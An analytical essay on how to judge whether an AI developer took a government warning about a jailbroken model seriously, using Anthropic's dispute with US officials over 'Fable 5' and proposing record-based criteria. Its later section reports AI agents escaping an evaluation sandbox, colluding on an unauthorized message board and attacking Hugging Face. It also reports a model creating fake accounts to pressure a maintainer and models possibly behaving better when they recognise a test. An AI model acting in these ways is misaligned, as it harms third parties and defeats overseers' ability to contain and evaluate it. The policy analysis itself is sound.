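A complaint that a developer didn't take a warning seriously can mean that it ignored repeated warnings, even if it later published an excellent notice about the repair. It can also mean that the developer replied promptly and investigated honestly but refused to do what the sender wanted. When an anonymous person familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" over Fable 5, the phrase could have had either meaning.

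### Four different charges

"Not serious" can mean at least four things.

- The developer did not listen. Nobody with the authority to act read the warning or answered it.
- The developer did not investigate. Somebody answered, but nobody checked whether the weakness was real.
- The developer disagreed about severity. It looked into the weakness and decided that it mattered less than the agency thought.
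- The developer refused the remedy. It would not do what the agency asked, such as withdrawing the model.

A 2014 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case is a good example of a company not listening to a warning. A security researcher had used a web form to warn Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, about a flaw in its iPhone app. According to the FTC, the customer service system misfiled the warning as a password problem, sent an automated reply and marked it as resolved.

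A developer that disagrees with an agency about a vulnerability's severity may have investigated it more thoroughly than the agency did. Suppose an agency reports a jailbreak on Monday and asks the developer to withdraw the model. By Tuesday the developer has repeated the jailbreak 50 times and found that five weaker models give the same answers without a jailbreak. It sends the agency its results and promises a retrained classifier by Friday, but keeps the model running. The developer has taken the warning seriously, even if the agency is furious with its decision.

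A developer that disputes a warning is not taking it seriously if it will neither run the test that could prove it wrong nor let anyone else run it. The same is true if it gives every report the same answer, such as that no model is perfect. A refusal is hard to defend if the developer gives no reason or proposes no alternative to the requested remedy. A developer can reasonably refuse to withdraw a model permanently on weak evidence, but it needs a much better reason to refuse a two-day pause when the worst case is severe and nobody has yet ruled it out.

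Complying with a government request is poor evidence that a developer took the warning seriously. A developer that switches off a model as soon as an official asks, but never finds out what was wrong, will probably release the same weakness again in its next model.

### Standards from corporate crime and consumer protection

US prosecutors face a similar problem when an employee breaks the law and the company says it did its best to prevent this. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions to ask about the company's efforts. All three apply fairly well to AI developers.

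1. Is the programme well designed? An AI developer would need a reporting channel that somebody reads, a way of rating severity, and a named person who can restrict a model on a Saturday night.
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough money and authority behind it? Prosecutors look for deals that the company stopped or changed because its compliance staff objected. For a developer, the equivalent is a launch that the safety team delayed.
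3. Does it work in practice? Prosecutors ask how quickly the company investigates, how high up the findings go, and whether anyone looked for the root cause.

Anthropic's programme was better designed on 1 July than on 12 June, because Anthropic announced round-the-clock monitoring and the HackerOne programme on 30 June.

The guidance also protects companies from being judged in hindsight. Prosecutors assess a programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. The department adds that misconduct alone does not prove that a programme failed, and by the same reasoning, a jailbreak alone does not prove that a developer was careless.

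The Justice Department adopted a new policy on corporate crime in March 2026 but kept most of these standards. Prosecutors still weigh the speed and completeness of a company's cooperation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the department still expects companies to find and address root causes.

Consumer-protection law offers a second standard, "reasonable security". The FTC can act against a company whose practices cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It has applied this test to companies that protected customers' data poorly. The FTC has said that the law does not require perfect security and that a breach alone does not show a violation. What counts as reasonable depends on how much harm a failure could do and on the cost of better protection. The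 maker of a Mythos-level model therefore has to do far more than the maker of a recipe chatbot.

"Reasonable" works better as a standard for judging past conduct than as an instruction. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme, because the order was unenforceable without specifying what the laboratory had to do. An agency that tells a developer to make its safeguards reasonable has the same problem.

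### A test based on records

Outsiders cannot see whether an executive cares about safety. They can check what the company did if somebody gives them the records.

| What to check | Where to find it | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first technical reply | Emails and call logs | An engineer asks for the prompts and model version within hours | An automated reply, or only a press statement |
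| Seniority and number of staff | Meeting lists and staff assignments | People who can change the safeguard, and somebody who can restrict the model | Only lawyers and lobbyists |
| Whether anyone reproduced the finding | Dated test logs | Many attempts, including on harder tasks | "We could not reproduce it" after one try |
| Interim measures | Change logs and account suspensions | A search for other users of the technique, and a temporary limit | Nothing changes until the permanent fix |
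| Reasons for any refusal | Written replies | Reasons based on the evidence, and a statement of what would change the developer's mind | An argument that would fit any report |
| Willingness to be retested | Agreements with testers | Outsiders test the fix and may publish the result | Only the developer tests it |
| Candour about what remained | Public statements, compared with internal results | A residual rate, and prompt correction of errors | "We have patched this" |

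Whether the developer reproduced the vulnerability and took interim measures should count most. A quick reply is weak evidence of seriousness, since anyone can answer an email without understanding it. The acceptable response time also depends on the report. A day is acceptable for a jailbreak that produces tutorial code but slow for one that attackers are already using against hospitals.

The records need timestamps because the developer should be judged on what it knew when it acted. Refusing a pause before seeing any evidence is different from refusing one after reading a full report, and the two may be only three hours apart.

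The list deliberately omits tone because nobody can audit how people feel. Good relations with officials are useful to a company, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an attitude fix might resolve the June dispute, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

### Anthropic's conduct, line by line

**First reply.** Anthropic's side says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, Lawrence reported. A person close to the company says Amodei was on the phone within an hour and a quarter of officials' first request, which is quick for the chief executive of a large company. Officials have a better complaint about the days before. Multiple sources told Lawrence that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June 2 order, so the company had reason to keep somebody senior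 on call.

Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass "promptly", according to Herrera and Nolan, but neither company has published the date of that message or Anthropic's answer. The charge that Anthropic didn't listen has some merit if it had the report on Wednesday and did nothing until Friday, but almost none if the report arrived on Thursday night.

**Seniority and number of staff.** Anthropic does well here. Amodei joined three calls on Friday, and on Saturday Tom Brown and the policy chief, Sarah Heck, spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross, according to Quartz (2026). Senior safeguards researchers followed within two days. The officials' best argument is that the engineers appeared only after the letter, and that on Friday afternoon officials had heard mostly from a chief executive defending his product. Anthropic can reply that officials had asked for him. Anthropic has not said how many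 people worked on the bypass on Friday.

**Reproduction.** By Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same flaws. Some officials agreed. Several told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story, *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Dozens of security practitioners took a similar view in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

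The officials' best answer is that Anthropic has not described a trial on harder code. The company had a particular reason to run one because UK AISI had reported substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak on launch day.

**Interim measures.** Anthropic did worst on this criterion. Both models apparently ran unchanged until the company shut them down on Friday night. Anthropic kept 30 days of customer data so it could search for other people using techniques like Amazon's, but it has not said whether it did. It could also have limited new accounts or sent more security questions to Opus 4.8 over the weekend.

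In Anthropic's defence, officials gave it 90 minutes and, by its account, no details, so it did not know what to limit. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, a temporary limit would have protected nobody. But Anthropic could not be sure on Friday that the technique would produce nothing beyond that exploit, and a weekend of cautious filtering would have done the company little harm.

Anthropic published its reasons for refusing the same night, and most of them were specific to the report. The exception was its argument that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases, which would apply equally to dangerous and harmless jailbreaks. Anthropic did not say what evidence would have persuaded it to pause.

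Critics found the refusal inconsistent with what Anthropic had said for years. Sacks pointed out that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The Decoder quoted Amodei's 2023 remark that "a jailbreak could be life or death". Someone can believe that and still think this jailbreak was trivial. But a company that has publicly warned about the danger of these skills should find it easier than most to accept a short pause while someone checks how serious the jailbreak is.

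*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated in meetings with CAISI researchers on 15 June that the concerns were overblown. Keeping the same view for three days is not a fault if the evidence has not changed.

**Retesting.** Anthropic let government researchers test its old and new safeguards. A US official gave a less flattering account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), saying that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington wanting to prove that they had already resolved everything and were only fine-tuning. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA then told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it had to make more.

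If that is right, Anthropic overrated its fix, and outside testing corrected the error. It also means that Anthropic accepted an unwelcome result and went back to work, as a serious developer does. The official's account is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's report that CAISI found both sets of safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but the first repair left a gap.

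Anthropic's record on **candour** is mixed. In its statement of 12 June, it left out the demonstration exploit. It also gave an assurance that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but did not mention that UK AISI had made progress towards one. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic corrected the first omission and admitted that the fix had drawbacks. Officials may have rejected an earlier version of the fix, but if they did, Anthropic did not mention it in that post.

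On these records, the charges that Anthropic did not listen and did not investigate look weak, unless Amazon's message turns out to have sat unread. Anthropic disagreed about severity, with good but incomplete evidence. The officials' criticism is strongest on Anthropic's decision not to pause, because it offered no temporary limit instead. Its conduct after the letter was better in almost every respect, though by then its two best models were offline.

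### What later events can and cannot prove

The fact that Anthropic eventually fixed the bypass does not by itself show that it should have agreed to do so on the first day. US courts apply a similar principle under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. One reason for the rule is that companies would hesitate to repair anything if every repair counted as an admission of negligence.

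The argument is also illogical. Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could sell Fable 5 again, so it had reason to train the new classifier even if it thought the bypass was harmless. If a defendant disputes that a repair was feasible, a court may admit the later repair as evidence that it was. The new classifier similarly shows that Anthropic could block the technique within three weeks, but not that it could have done so in a single Friday afternoon.

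That the bypass turned out to be minor doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's response was adequate. A low severity rating supports a developer only if the developer had done the work to justify it at the time. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports, 90 minor and 10 serious. If it calls them all minor without reading them, it will be right 90% of the time and miss every serious one.

Anthropic had done part of that work by Friday night. If a later test showed that the technique failed on harder code, Anthropic's judgement on 12 June would look correct but also lucky, because Anthropic has not shown that it knew about this limit at the time.

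### Would a fix or a pause have prevented the order?

The person who complained that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously also claimed that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and these two claims need separate answers.

A fix rushed out on Friday would probably have failed, because no developer can train and test a classifier in an afternoon. If the official's account to Axios is accurate, even the changes Anthropic brought to Washington days later were inadequate.

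The claim about a pause is more plausible. The same official said that after the letter came, Amodei realised it meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick, who told him this was the goal. Anthropic could have taken them offline itself at three o'clock. Officials also described export controls as a last resort, and it is hard to see why they would have used them on a model that was already offline.

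The evidence on the other side is mostly about Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly threatened export controls over Mythos weeks earlier, and the NSA had pushed for them before Fable 5 came out, according to The Washington Post. The New York Times reported that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision, but both reports could be true if the agency pushed for controls in May or early June.

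A pause on Friday afternoon would therefore probably have spared Fable 5 an immediate order, but it might only have postponed one for Mythos 5. Four records would settle most of this:

- the first draft of Lutnick's letter, with its date and time
- notes of the Friday calls that show whether officials offered to hold back the letter in return for a pause, and for how long
- the time at which President Trump approved the order
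- anything the NSA wrote about export controls before 9 June

A draft from before Amazon's warning would seriously weaken the claim, while notes of a clear offer that Amodei turned down would strongly support it.

OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence. The company held back the general release of GPT-5.6 and talked to officials every day, and the department imposed no controls on the model. But the department also imposed none on GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

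### Two other responses in 2026

In a much worse incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its August *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

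OpenAI did not dispute the severity of the break-in and called it a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported that month. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Its chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of the agents' internet use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

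OpenAI handled interim measures better than Anthropic had in June. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because pausing training doesn't immediately take anything away from customers, whereas Anthropic would have had to switch off a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. OpenAI also did well on outside scrutiny, since METR's findings were public within weeks.

OpenAI did less well on root causes. Two months after the break-in, another model reached the internet when it should not have. The first round of measures may have left weak containment in place. A more favorable explanation is that OpenAI was by then watching closely enough to catch a small breach. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures address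 the cause much more directly than a pause does.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct before the break-in, so the later pauses do not rebut it. The Justice Department's practice of judging a company at two dates is useful here, because OpenAI could have been careless in July but become serious by November.

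The other incident that tested Anthropic that year also began in July, while UK AISI was evaluating Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often.

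Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It could easily have played down the incident by blaming the test conditions, since internet access was on and the cyber safeguards were off.

Anthropic may have accepted this finding more readily than Amazon's because the evidence was better. UK AISI could replay and vary the scenario, while in June officials gave the company a deadline and a verbal description. But admitting a fault in October was also far less risky for Anthropic, because nobody was about to take its model off the market. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

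### Who should judge

The agency that gave the warning knows the most about it, including anything classified, but it is also a party to the dispute. In June the Commerce Department imposed the controls, negotiated with Anthropic and decided when the fix was good enough. Officials who have taken a popular product away from the public look much better if the developer was at fault. An agency that wants to use a company's model also has a reason to be too lenient. The New York Times reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pushing forward a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA.

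A court can make both sides hand over emails and testify under oath, which would settle several disputed facts about 12 June. But a lawsuit can take years, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. Courts also tend to hear cases where something went wrong, so a precaution that looked excessive at the time can seem obvious by the time of the trial. Once a lawsuit is likely, a developer's lawyers will advise it to admit as little as possible.

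Independent evaluators such as METR can repeat the technical work, which few judges could. But they depend on developers for access and sometimes for income, and may lose both if they write a harsh report. They may also give too little weight to how a pause would affect customers, because they are experts in what models can do, not in how hospitals or banks use them.

A standing review panel is probably the best way to judge a response after the event. The United States had one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts. In 2024 it examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service the year before. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the break-in uncorrected for months. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the Trump administration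 dismissed its members in January 2025.

Members of such a panel would have their own biases, because most people who understand frontier models work for developers, have worked for them, or hope to. A panel for AI would need members who serve fixed terms and stand aside when a competitor or former employer is involved. It would also need the power to demand dated records from both the agency and the developer, and it could hire an evaluator to repeat the tests. The panel would be too slow to decide whether a model should stay available over a weekend, so the agency would still have to make that decision and explain it to the panel afterwards.
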